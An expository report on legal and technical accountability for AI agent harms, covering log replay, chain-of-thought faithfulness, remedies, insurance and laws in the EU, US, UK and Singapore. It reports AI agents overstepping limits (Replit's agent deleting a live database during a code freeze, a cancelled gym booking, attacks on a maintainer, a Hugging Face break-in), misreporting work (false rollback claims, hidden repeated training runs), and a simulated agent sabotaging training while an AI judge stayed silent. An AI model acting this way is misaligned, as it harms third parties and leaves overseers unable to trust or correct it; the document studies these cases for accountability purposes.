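Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs. With the declared settings, 42 reruns matched the original on every check, and 68 did when they reset the random-number generator before each step. Most of the mismatches were in printed messages. When they compared only the databases and final verdicts, those counts rose to 66 and 70. So a replay may be good enough to show which records an agent changed but not exactly what text it was responding to.

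*The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes replaying a run with the model's recorded responses, which avoids the randomness of generating new ones. This reconstructs the original run well, but if an investigator changes a step, the recorded responses no longer fit and the model has to generate new ones. The investigator can then establish only the probability of an outcome, so *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures how much changing a step shifts the distribution of outcomes.

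The outside world is a bigger obstacle. *Proof of Execution* (2026) points out that even a perfect replay is consistent only with the recorded context, and the world may have changed since. By now the Melbourne gym class has taken place and the booking company may have repaired the flaw. Even if nothing had changed, nobody should test the agent on real customers. The company could build a copy of its system as it was that day, but it might have little interest in that.

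Where a replay is possible, it can also test how people's decisions affected the outcome. An investigator could run MJ Rathbun 20 times with the combative lines in its personality file and 20 times without them, rejecting its code each time. If it attacked the maintainer 12 times with the lines and twice without, the lines would have made an attack more likely. They still might not have caused the attack on Shambaugh, because the agent sometimes attacked without them.

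### Why did the agent do it?

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. They generate this reasoning in much the same way as any other text, and it may leave out something that affected the result, even though it can look like a record of the agent's motives.

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. *Thought Branches* (2025) also describes hints that shift a model's answers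 without appearing in its reasoning.

The explanation shown to the user can leave out even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which one of 12 models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its visible answer. The rate ranged from about 20% to about 95% across models, so a court could not apply a single figure to every agent.

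*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection has some merit, since a person who reconsiders an option because a friend suggested it may then choose it for exactly the reasons they give. Mentioning the hint also proves little by itself, so *Lie to Me* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if the model relied on the hint to reach its answer, not if it mentioned the hint and then worked independently.

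In the gym case, even the agent's reasoning from before the cancellation would not settle whether the cancellation was a test. Replaying the case with nobody asking about the waiting list might help more. If the agent cancelled reservations just as often, the claim that it was testing the system would be more believable.

### Agents that misreported their own work

An agent's report can also be wrong about plain facts. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur. This happened during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. In a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that it had claimed to have "destroyed all database versions". He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

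Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the option. Either way, someone who believed it would have given up on data that could still be saved. He could have checked the claim without the agent, because a rollback also covers "any database changes", according to what appears to be Replit's own documentation, quoted in The Stack. The gym agent also reported that it could not undo its cancellation, but in that case the booking system's refusal code provides separate evidence.

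The research group Epoch AI found subtler problems in October 2026 after asking two agents, one running GPT-5.6 Sol and the other Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training AI models (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Both struggled, and both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up. Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing, although it described them in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye did not consider the write-ups directly untrue, but both write-ups left out that the methods did little, already existed, or both. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

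The transcripts disclosed more than the reports did, which is a good reason to keep them. But a statement in written reasoning is stronger evidence than the absence of one. The remark about fishing for checkpoints, for example, is hard to explain away. Without it, the repeated training runs would still have looked suspicious, and a list of runs would have revealed them.

Anyone judging an incident should therefore treat an agent's account as a lead and check it against records the agent could not write or edit. If the gym agent was testing for a flaw, the booking company's log might show that it tried to restore the reservation at once, before the user complained. If it was trying to move its user up, the log might show that it checked his new position straight after the cancellation. A manager should make the same kind of check before forwarding an agent's apology to a customer, because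 the apology may misstate what happened.

### When the log is missing

Sometimes there is nothing to check the account against. A court might then draw an adverse inference, meaning it assumes the missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it. Yao goes further and includes forensic logging in developers' duty of care, so failing to build it in could itself count as negligence.

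An obvious objection to a strict rule on missing logs is that it would punish honest people with few resources. If a florist's laptop breaks, she probably has no backup of her agent's log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes missing or detached logs as normal in real deployments. A large company can pay for storage and staff to maintain it, so the rule might help it win disputes against individuals who had behaved better.

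The objection is a good reason to look at why the log is missing before drawing any conclusion from it.

| Why there is no log | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Someone deleted it after learning of the harm | Assume it contradicted that person's account |
| The operator switched logging off for an agent that could affect other people | Resolve doubts against the operator |
| The software kept no log unless users asked for one | Resolve doubts against the software's developer |
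| A crash or a broken device destroyed it | Assume nothing, and rely on other parties' records |

Small size alone should not excuse an operator from keeping records. MJ Rathbun's operator may have been one person, but deliberately split the agent's work, and with it the record, among several providers. Anyone who does this should have to keep a complete copy.

The inference should also cover only what the log would have settled. If the gym user had deleted his messages after the ABC's report, a court could fairly assume he asked about the waiting list before the agent cancelled the reservation, since that order is worse for him. It should not assume he asked for the stranger's removal, which nobody has alleged.

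If the florist lost the log innocently, the loss would mainly hurt her. A customer whose order her agent cancelled could rely on the cancellation email as evidence, but without the log the florist would find it harder to recover the cost from the company that sold her the agent.

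## The remedy: stopping, undoing, compensating and correcting

Even if every log in the gym case had survived and everyone had agreed that the user was entirely to blame, the stranger would still have been missing from the waiting list. The user had already told his agent to put the stranger back, but the booking system had rejected the request. He could have offered money if he had known whom to pay, but he could not reinstate another customer or repair the booking software.

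There are five main remedies, and each requires something that a finding of responsibility does not provide.

| Remedy | What it requires | In the gym case |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | Someone who notices in time, and a control outside the agent | The user learned of the cancellation too late |
| Reversing its acts | Knowledge of the earlier state, and the right to restore it | The gym could probably have done this, but the user could not |
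| Compensating the injured | A known victim, and someone with money | Nobody appears to have contacted the stranger |
| Explaining to them | A way to reach them, and someone who knows what happened | The user knew, but told only the software provider and the press |
| Correcting what failed | A known cause, and authority over the faulty system or practice | The software provider heard about the flaw, but may not have fixed it |

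Identifying the person responsible helps because a court can order them to act. But they cannot carry out the order if they lack the necessary money, access or information.

### Stopping the agent

The ability to stop an agent is most useful when harm builds up over many steps. DeBardeleben (2026) notes in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. Someone who noticed on the first day might have stopped the agents before they took most of those actions. The gym cancellation was a single command, so only a check beforehand could have prevented it.

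DeBardeleben recommends keeping the stop mechanism outside the agent, so that stopping it does not depend on the agent following an instruction. In *Who is responsible for agentic AI?*, Rens and Haller (2025) say regulations should require that people be able to interrupt an agent.

Stopping an agent can also do damage. If an agent is moving customer records to a new system and deleting the old ones as it goes, switching it off halfway leaves both systems incomplete. Whoever can stop the agent therefore needs to know what it has finished and who will take over.

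Outsiders usually have no such control. Scott Shambaugh could not switch off MJ Rathbun, and he did not know who could.

### What can be undone?

An agent's acts fall roughly into three classes.

| Class | Example | Sensible rule before delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a document that has a saved earlier version | Let the agent act, and keep a log |
| Reversible at a cost | Booking a hotel that charges a cancellation fee | Set a spending limit, and ask above it |
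| Irreversible | Emailing a confidential file to a competitor | Ask a person every time |

A command's class depends on its consequence, so the same command can belong to any of the three. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that restoring a file does not retract a release that has already gone out. Restoring a database from last night's backup recovers yesterday's orders but loses any placed this morning.

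Whether an act can be undone also depends on who is trying to undo it, and when. Gym staff could probably have reinstated the stranger in a minute. The agent could not reverse the cancellation, because it had no right to restore another customer's place. Once the class was over, the gym could not have reversed it either.

The agent discovered that it could not undo the cancellation only when it tried to, after the harm was done. The user could have foreseen the problem without knowing about the flaw. Anyone who leaves a waiting list and rejoins it normally goes to the back, so cancelling even his own place would have lost him his position. A rule that the agent must ask before removing anything from a queue would have protected the stranger.

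An agent chooses its steps after it has been given the task, so nobody can classify them all in advance as reversible or irreversible. People can still classify broad kinds of command, such as deleting, paying, sending and publishing, and treat anything unfamiliar as irreversible until someone has checked. They should not leave the classification to the agent, which can be wrong, as Replit's agent was about the rollback.

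People approve carelessly when they get too many requests, so approval is best reserved for actions that are hard to repair. Shi and DiFranzo similarly argue that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping a person involved particularly where an agent may deal with other users or outside services, advice that would have covered the gym booking.

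### Escaping a contract

When the harm is an unwanted contract, the law can sometimes undo it by releasing one side. Two sets of rules deal specifically with contracts made through software.

The first is the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act's term "electronic agent" refers to software that deals with people without human review, so it covers a simple order form as well as an AI agent.

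Suppose a woman wants 10 chairs but types 100 into a shop's automated ordering system, which places the order without letting her check it. Under section 10 of the Act, she can escape the order if, on learning of her error, she:

- promptly tells the shop about it and that she did not intend to be bound;
- takes reasonable steps to return the chairs, following any reasonable instructions from the shop;
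- has not used the chairs or benefited from them.

The shop cannot remove this right through its terms and conditions. It can avoid the problem by showing a confirmation screen, so the rule gives businesses a reason to add one.

This right protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software. It would not have helped Sebastian Heyneman, whose own agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship, so he would have had to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Section 10 also contains a rule that can cover machine errors. If two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of a transmission error that the procedure would have caught. For example, two firms might agree that their agents will send back every order over $5,000 for confirmation.

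The second set of rules comes from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law. Its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide, is a template that countries can adopt. Unless the parties to a contract have agreed otherwise, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Article 8 then offers a limited escape. The other party cannot rely on the action if both of these are true:

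- the person responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

A case like *Quoine* fits Article 8 well, because any trader would see from a price 250 times the going rate that something had gone wrong. Heyneman would probably have failed on the second condition. 24,000 Swiss francs is not an obviously absurd price for a corporate sponsorship in Davos, so the organisers may have had no reason to suspect that he knew nothing about it. The article therefore helps people more when their agents' mistakes are obvious to the other party.

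Article 8 is also optional, because some of those who worked on the text thought existing contract law was enough. It applies only between the parties to a contract, and the gym stranger had no contract with the user. Article 7 might have helped the stranger indirectly, because if the cancellation counts as the user's act, the gym can hardly claim that the stranger gave up the place. That argument would still depend on whether a place on a waiting list is a contractual right.

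Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in August 2025 the European Commission was considering whether to build the UN text into EU law or to rely on recommendations and voluntary contract terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could put in their contracts without waiting for legislation, although the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

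### Outsiders who don't know whom to ask

Neither rule helps much if a person never dealt with the agent. Shi and DiFranzo studied how often such people appear in public descriptions of AI agents, and whether those descriptions give them any way to respond. They examined 63 documents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

| Feature | Clearly described | Partly | Unclear | Absent or not applicable |
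|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Ways to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 3 |
| Ways to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Shi and DiFranzo found that nearly half of the documents clearly acknowledged effects on outsiders but rarely provided for notice, a recognised right to complain, an identifier for the action, or a route for challenging it. The only document with a clear way to challenge an action was about designing AI in general and did not describe a working agent.

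These figures do not show that only one agent in 63 has a complaints procedure. The researchers chose documents with a lot of technical detail, one person did most of the coding, and research papers have little reason to discuss complaints. Companies may also have procedures they do not publish, although outsiders cannot use a procedure they have not been told about.

People affected by an AI agent's action need notice of it and, separately, a way to challenge it. The gym stranger apparently had neither, while Shambaugh had notice but no way to challenge. A useful message to the stranger might have read: "Another customer's AI agent cancelled your place at 10.14. Reply by 6 p.m. to have it restored." The deadline matters because a right to challenge the cancellation is of little use after the class.

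### Where the money comes from

An injured person can win in court and still receive nothing if the defendant has no money. Rens and Haller favour holding service providers liable partly because providers are often best able to pay.

Insurance could help, and the law could require it for anyone whose agent can affect other people's accounts or property, as many countries require it for drivers. Yao notes that insurance settles who pays but not who was responsible, and that on its own it can create moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will cover the loss. Insurers can reduce this by charging careless customers more.

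Compulsory insurance would be harder to enforce for agents than for cars, which have number plates, because anyone can run OpenClaw on a laptop without telling the authorities. It would be easier to require insurance from companies that sell agents, or to require proof of insurance before certifying an agent to use a platform. Neither requirement would catch someone like MJ Rathbun's operator.

Compulsory insurance also depends on insurers being willing to offer it, and in 2026 many were becoming more reluctant. Existing policies had often covered losses involving AI because they did not mention AI, a situation known as "silent AI". In December 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reported that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far.

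In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), one of them removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a language model fits that description.

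The phrase "arising out of" will cause disputes. If an AI agent draws up a rota and an overtired driver then crashes, the insurer might say that the crash arose from the rota, while the haulage firm would say it was an ordinary road accident. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional errors policies and that most brokers' clients have not checked theirs.

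Some insurers are instead moving towards covering AI risks. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that 14 of the 26 expressly offered some AI cover. The comparison relied on insurers' public statements, which may suggest broader cover than the contracts provide. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a start-up, Harbor, that raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes insurance from the agent's provider, because users' recourse now depends on human processes and compensation may not match their losses.

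The hardest losses to insure are those that hit many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $10,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $1 million, and rarely many more. But if every firm's agent uses the same model, and the only risk is a 1% chance a year that the model fails for all of them, the insurer still pays an average of $1 million a year but owes $100 million in a year when the model fails.

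*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so this danger is real. It argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they work together on standards and data. That forecast is probably somewhat optimistic, since the lead author works for a company that insures AI and many of the others work in insurance. Yet even this paper accepts that private insurance alone won't cover the worst disasters, and it suggests adding a mutual insurer owned by the developers of advanced models, bonds whose investors lose money in a catastrophe, and government support.

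A compensation fund could pay people whom insurance doesn't cover. Many countries have one for victims of uninsured or untraced drivers. A fund paid for by developers or insurers could compensate someone in Shambaugh's position and recover the money from the operator if the operator were later identified. It would have to rely on evidence from the victim, and careful companies would help pay for harm caused by careless ones. For a lost place in a gym class, the paperwork would cost more than the place was worth, and a free class from the gym would be quicker.

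### Correcting what failed

Compensating one person does not protect others from the same harm. The gym could have given the stranger a free class every week while its booking software still accepted cancellations from anyone.

To correct a failure, someone has to connect it to its cause, which is difficult when each company sees only a few small complaints. Rens and Haller propose trace codes that would let investigators link related failures. Insurers can also help, since they see claims from many companies. Trout and colleagues note that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. They also describe the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice data and used it to improve medical practice, helping to reduce deaths sharply. They suggest that insurers could require a technical report before settling a major claim about an AI agent.

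The cause may also be a working practice. After the Kiro outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which retraining Kiro would not have achieved.

### Who feels the penalty?

Penalties are supposed to both prevent harm and respond to it, but it is unclear how they can do either when software chooses the harmful step. DeBardeleben's main argument, published in August 2026, is that sanctions reach the people and institutions around an AI agent but never the process that selected the action. DeBardeleben calls this "accountability asymmetry".

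In DeBardeleben's argument, a scientist tempted to hide a fault in a computer simulation knows that discovery could end their career, and this affects the decision before anything happens. An AI agent told to get the same simulation to finish has no career to lose, and it might loosen a tolerance or switch off the check that reveals the fault. It might even predict the consequences accurately and still take the shortcut, if its training or instructions favour finishing. Engineers can alter the model afterwards, but DeBardeleben regards that as repair, since the threat of alteration did not restrain the agent when it acted.

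Giving agents something to lose could make matters worse. DeBardeleben warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist being shut down or hide its defects.

Liability can work without deterring the machine itself. The law holds manufacturers and airlines responsible for what an autopilot does, and they respond by building and operating it more carefully. Liability for AI agents can work in the same way, by giving developers a reason to add a pause before deletions and deployers a reason to narrow permissions. A company can also change every copy of its software at once, which no employer can do with staff.

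DeBardeleben accepts much of this, but argues that liability has to be built into the design before the agent acts, or it will only help explain a failure afterwards. In practice, DeBardeleben proposes separating the process that suggests an action from the one that approves it, and having other reviewers check the pattern of actions over time. A second AI model is not always an independent reviewer. In simulations by Anthropic, a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge did not report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

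The reply seems right for harms that companies can anticipate, but weaker for new ones. A human assistant's fear of dismissal discourages even misconduct the employer never thought to forbid, whereas a pause before deletions does not stop an agent from publishing an attack on a volunteer. Training can give a model more general restraint, but the reliability of that restraint has to be tested, because the model has no personal stake in behaving well.

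Liability changes what companies build only if the people harmed make claims. Suppose a company's agents wrongly cancel 100 bookings a year, at an average loss of $500, and a confirmation step would prevent this for $20,000 a year. If every victim claims, the company pays $50,000 a year, so it should add the step. If only one in ten claims, because the rest never learn that an agent was involved, the company pays $5,000, and leaving the fault alone is cheaper. Requiring companies to notify the people affected would change this calculation more than a harsher penalty for whoever approved the agent.

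## How existing laws divide the chain

Whether an injured person has a claim at all depends on the country and on the kind of harm. Legislators wrote most of the laws that might apply to AI agents with something else in mind, such as faulty goods or self-driving cars, and each law deals with only part of the chain. Four questions make them easier to compare:

- Whose objective counts when someone judges what the agent did?
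- How does the law treat the decision to delegate?
- What does it require anyone to record?
- What remedy follows?

### "The AI did it"

The simplest defence for a company is that its software acted by itself. Air Canada made a similar argument in a small-claims case in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Moffatt bought full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel.

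In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

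Rivers still had to find that the airline had been careless. He found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He did not need to know the chatbot's instructions, because he judged what Moffatt had seen and saved in a screenshot. Air Canada damaged its case by producing little evidence. It relied on contract terms without supplying them, and it disputed Moffatt's figure of $380 for the reduced fare without offering another. Rivers drew an adverse inference and accepted the $380. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

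The ruling is less important as a precedent than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court. The facts were also simple, because one company owned the chatbot, the website and the fare policy, and the injured person was its customer. When an AI agent acts on another company's system, the chain usually includes more parties.

California has put a similar principle into a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that is alleged to have caused harm, and it bars them from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Maggy Krell, the assembly member behind the law, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, statement from her office,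 2025).

The ban is narrow. Defendants can still use any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can still present evidence that another person or entity was at fault. An analysis by the California Legislature records that senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained. If the gym incident had happened in California and the stranger had sued the user, AB 316 would probably have sorted his arguments like this:

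| The user's argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| The agent cancelled the place by itself, so I am not liable | No |
| Nobody could have expected my request to lead to a cancellation | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability |
| No place came free that week, so the stranger lost nothing | Yes, as evidence on causation |
| The booking company should have checked who was cancelling | Yes, as evidence of someone else's fault |
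| The agent was 60% at fault | Probably not, because this is the barred defence with a number attached |

The first two arguments are hard to tell apart. AB 316 bars a lawyer from arguing that "the agent chose this", but the lawyer may still argue that "nobody could foresee that the agent would choose this", and the statute gives courts no test for distinguishing them. A commentary on Mondaq calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems fair. Defendants cannot blame the software, but the stranger would still have to prove that the user or a company had done something wrong.

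### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs. It has no separate rules for agents, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that it does not define the term. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover agents, but describes the Commission's thinking as "only preliminary".

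The duties most relevant to accountability apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and safety components in certain products. An agent that books gym classes or edits code would not normally qualify, so these duties would probably not have affected the gym, MJ Rathbun or Kiro incidents.

These rules do not apply to anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates.

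| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Those used in listed areas, such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| Those in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. It could matter a great deal for agents, because developers often replace the AI model inside them, and regulators will have to decide when that counts as a significant design change.

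Suppose a Spanish retailer starts using a newly released recruitment agent in 2028, and the agent begins rejecting every applicant over 50. The Act's main requirements would apply in roughly this order.

1. The agent's provider, meaning the company that sells it under its own name, must build it to log events automatically, under the European Commission's *Article 12*. It must also design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.
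2. The retailer must follow the provider's instructions, tell applicants that it is using the system, and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties come from the European Commission's *Article 26*.
3. The retailer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
4. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, the retailer must suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also report any serious incident to the provider immediately.
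5. The provider must report a serious incident to the regulator within 15 days of either company learning of it. Unlawful age discrimination would probably count. The European Commission's *Article 73* shortens the limit to 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
6. The provider must investigate, but it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes before telling the authorities.

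Requiring that overseers have authority and support is much better than requiring only their signature. An employer that gave one reviewer sixty decisions an hour would struggle to show that it had supported them. In the text quoted by Mishcon de Reya, the Act also calls for overseers to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, though awareness alone may not help much if they have no time.

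The logging rule is vaguer, because Article 12 lists specific contents only for certain biometric systems, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. The log for the retailer's agent must help to identify risks and monitor operation, but whether it must include the exact instructions is open to argument. Six months may also be too short, since a rejected applicant might learn of the pattern only when a newspaper reports it a year later.

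The Act judges a system largely by its intended purpose, which the provider defines. If the retailer told an ordinary office assistant to rank applicants, the retailer would change that purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. Under the Digital Omnibus, the assistant's original developer would then have to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A developer of general-purpose agents can therefore avoid these duties by including such a statement, even if its customers carry on using the agent much as before.

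It is unclear when the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus did not postpone that article, while Digital Policy Alert treats the duty as already applying to AI in some regulated products. But the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see how a provider could break it before those rules apply. A separate duty to report serious incidents covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", as Latham & Watkins explains, and it has applied since August 2025. For now, the company that trained a model may have to report a serious incident even when the company using the agent does not have to.

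Once the high-risk rules apply, the rejected applicants could complain to a regulator, which can impose fines, and ask the retailer to explain the agent's part in the decision. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have also been able to use the EU's collective-action procedure for breaches of the AI Act. But the Act gives the applicants no right to damages, so they would have to seek them under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

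### Compensation in the EU

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also have presumed, in certain circumstances, that a defendant's fault had led to what the AI did. If a company had ignored an instruction to monitor its agent, for example, the victim might not have had to prove how better monitoring would have changed the agent's behaviour. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against the people and companies that use AI agents therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules about fault.

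Claims against manufacturers will soon become easier in the EU. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects without proof of carelessness. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The new directive covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date, and a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

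Suppose a family buys an AI agent in 2027 to tidy their laptop, and it deletes ten years of photographs. They have to prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the court can consider how any ability to learn after sale affects the product. The family probably does not know why the agent deleted the photographs, but the directive gives them several kinds of help.

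If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as the agent's logs. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court must then presume a defect if any of these is true:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage;
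- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the family establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it. In very technical cases, if the family would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link even after disclosure, they need only show that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may limit that defence.

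These rules would reverse the usual advantage of the party that holds the log, but they do not require anyone to create one. If a company never recorded the agent's steps, it has no log to disclose, and the court would have to decide whether to treat the missing log as a failure to produce evidence or to apply the rule on excessive difficulty.

The bigger limitation is that the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes. The family could recover the cost of restoring their photographs. The gym stranger lost only a chance of a place, and Sebastian Heyneman lost only money on the Davos sponsorship, so neither could claim. A company that lost its tax records could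 not claim because it is not an individual, and Scott Shambaugh could not claim for damage to his reputation. The directive works well for people physically injured by an AI agent, but agents that work through websites mostly cause other kinds of harm.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance for organisations specifically on AI agents. Organisations that use agents remain liable under Singapore's existing laws.

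The framework follows the chain more closely than the AI Act does. It advises an organisation to first decide whether a task suits an agent, then limit the tools and data the agent can access. Under this advice, the organisation should require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps. It should also divide responsibilities among its managers, technical teams and users, and set the duties of outside developers and suppliers by contract. It should give the agent an identity traceable to a person or department, test the agent before use, monitor it afterwards, and tell users what it can do.

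It also recognises that approval can become a formality, and recommends training approvers and auditing whether their oversight works. Amazon would have avoided the Kiro outage if it had set its engineers' permissions according to this advice. But guidance works best for organisations that already want to be careful. An injured outsider cannot enforce it directly, although a lawyer might cite it in court as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done.

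### Taking responsibility out of the driver's seat

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than any of these in moving responsibility from an individual to a company. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person inside monitoring it or the road. The government must also publish safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

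Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for how the vehicle drives itself. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if the vehicle breaks the speed limit while driving itself. They still have other duties, such as making sure children wear seat belts, and must be fit to take over if the vehicle signals them to. The vehicle must give them enough time to take over, and their protection ends when that time runs out.

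The Act would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez in the Uber crash in Tempe, because her job was to monitor a test car. But it does prevent a company from advertising a car as driving itself while its customer remains criminally responsible for failing to watch it.

Regulators can require the company to collect and share data, order it to put things right, fine it or suspend its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. People injured by a self-driving car can claim under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. It makes the insurer pay first, then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

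This Act probably covers the chain more completely than any of the other laws, but its main scheme is not yet operating. The government has said it aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### Could an AI agent have an authorised company?

There is a good case for copying the model. The seller of an agent knows more about it than a customer does, can change every copy at once, and can buy insurance. A customer would no longer have to approve fifty actions an hour without really supervising them. The takeover rule would also improve on most approval prompts, because it makes the system give a person enough time to take over before responsibility passes back to them.

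This approach is hard to extend to general-purpose agents because driving is one task. Most people agree on what careful driving looks like, and the passenger's choice of destination makes little difference to it. A general-purpose agent might book a class and then negotiate a contract, so an inspector could not test it against "a careful and competent human" without specifying the kind of person and the task. The user also controls much more than a destination, and it would be absurd to give someone like MJ Rathbun's operator immunity for the results of their instructions.

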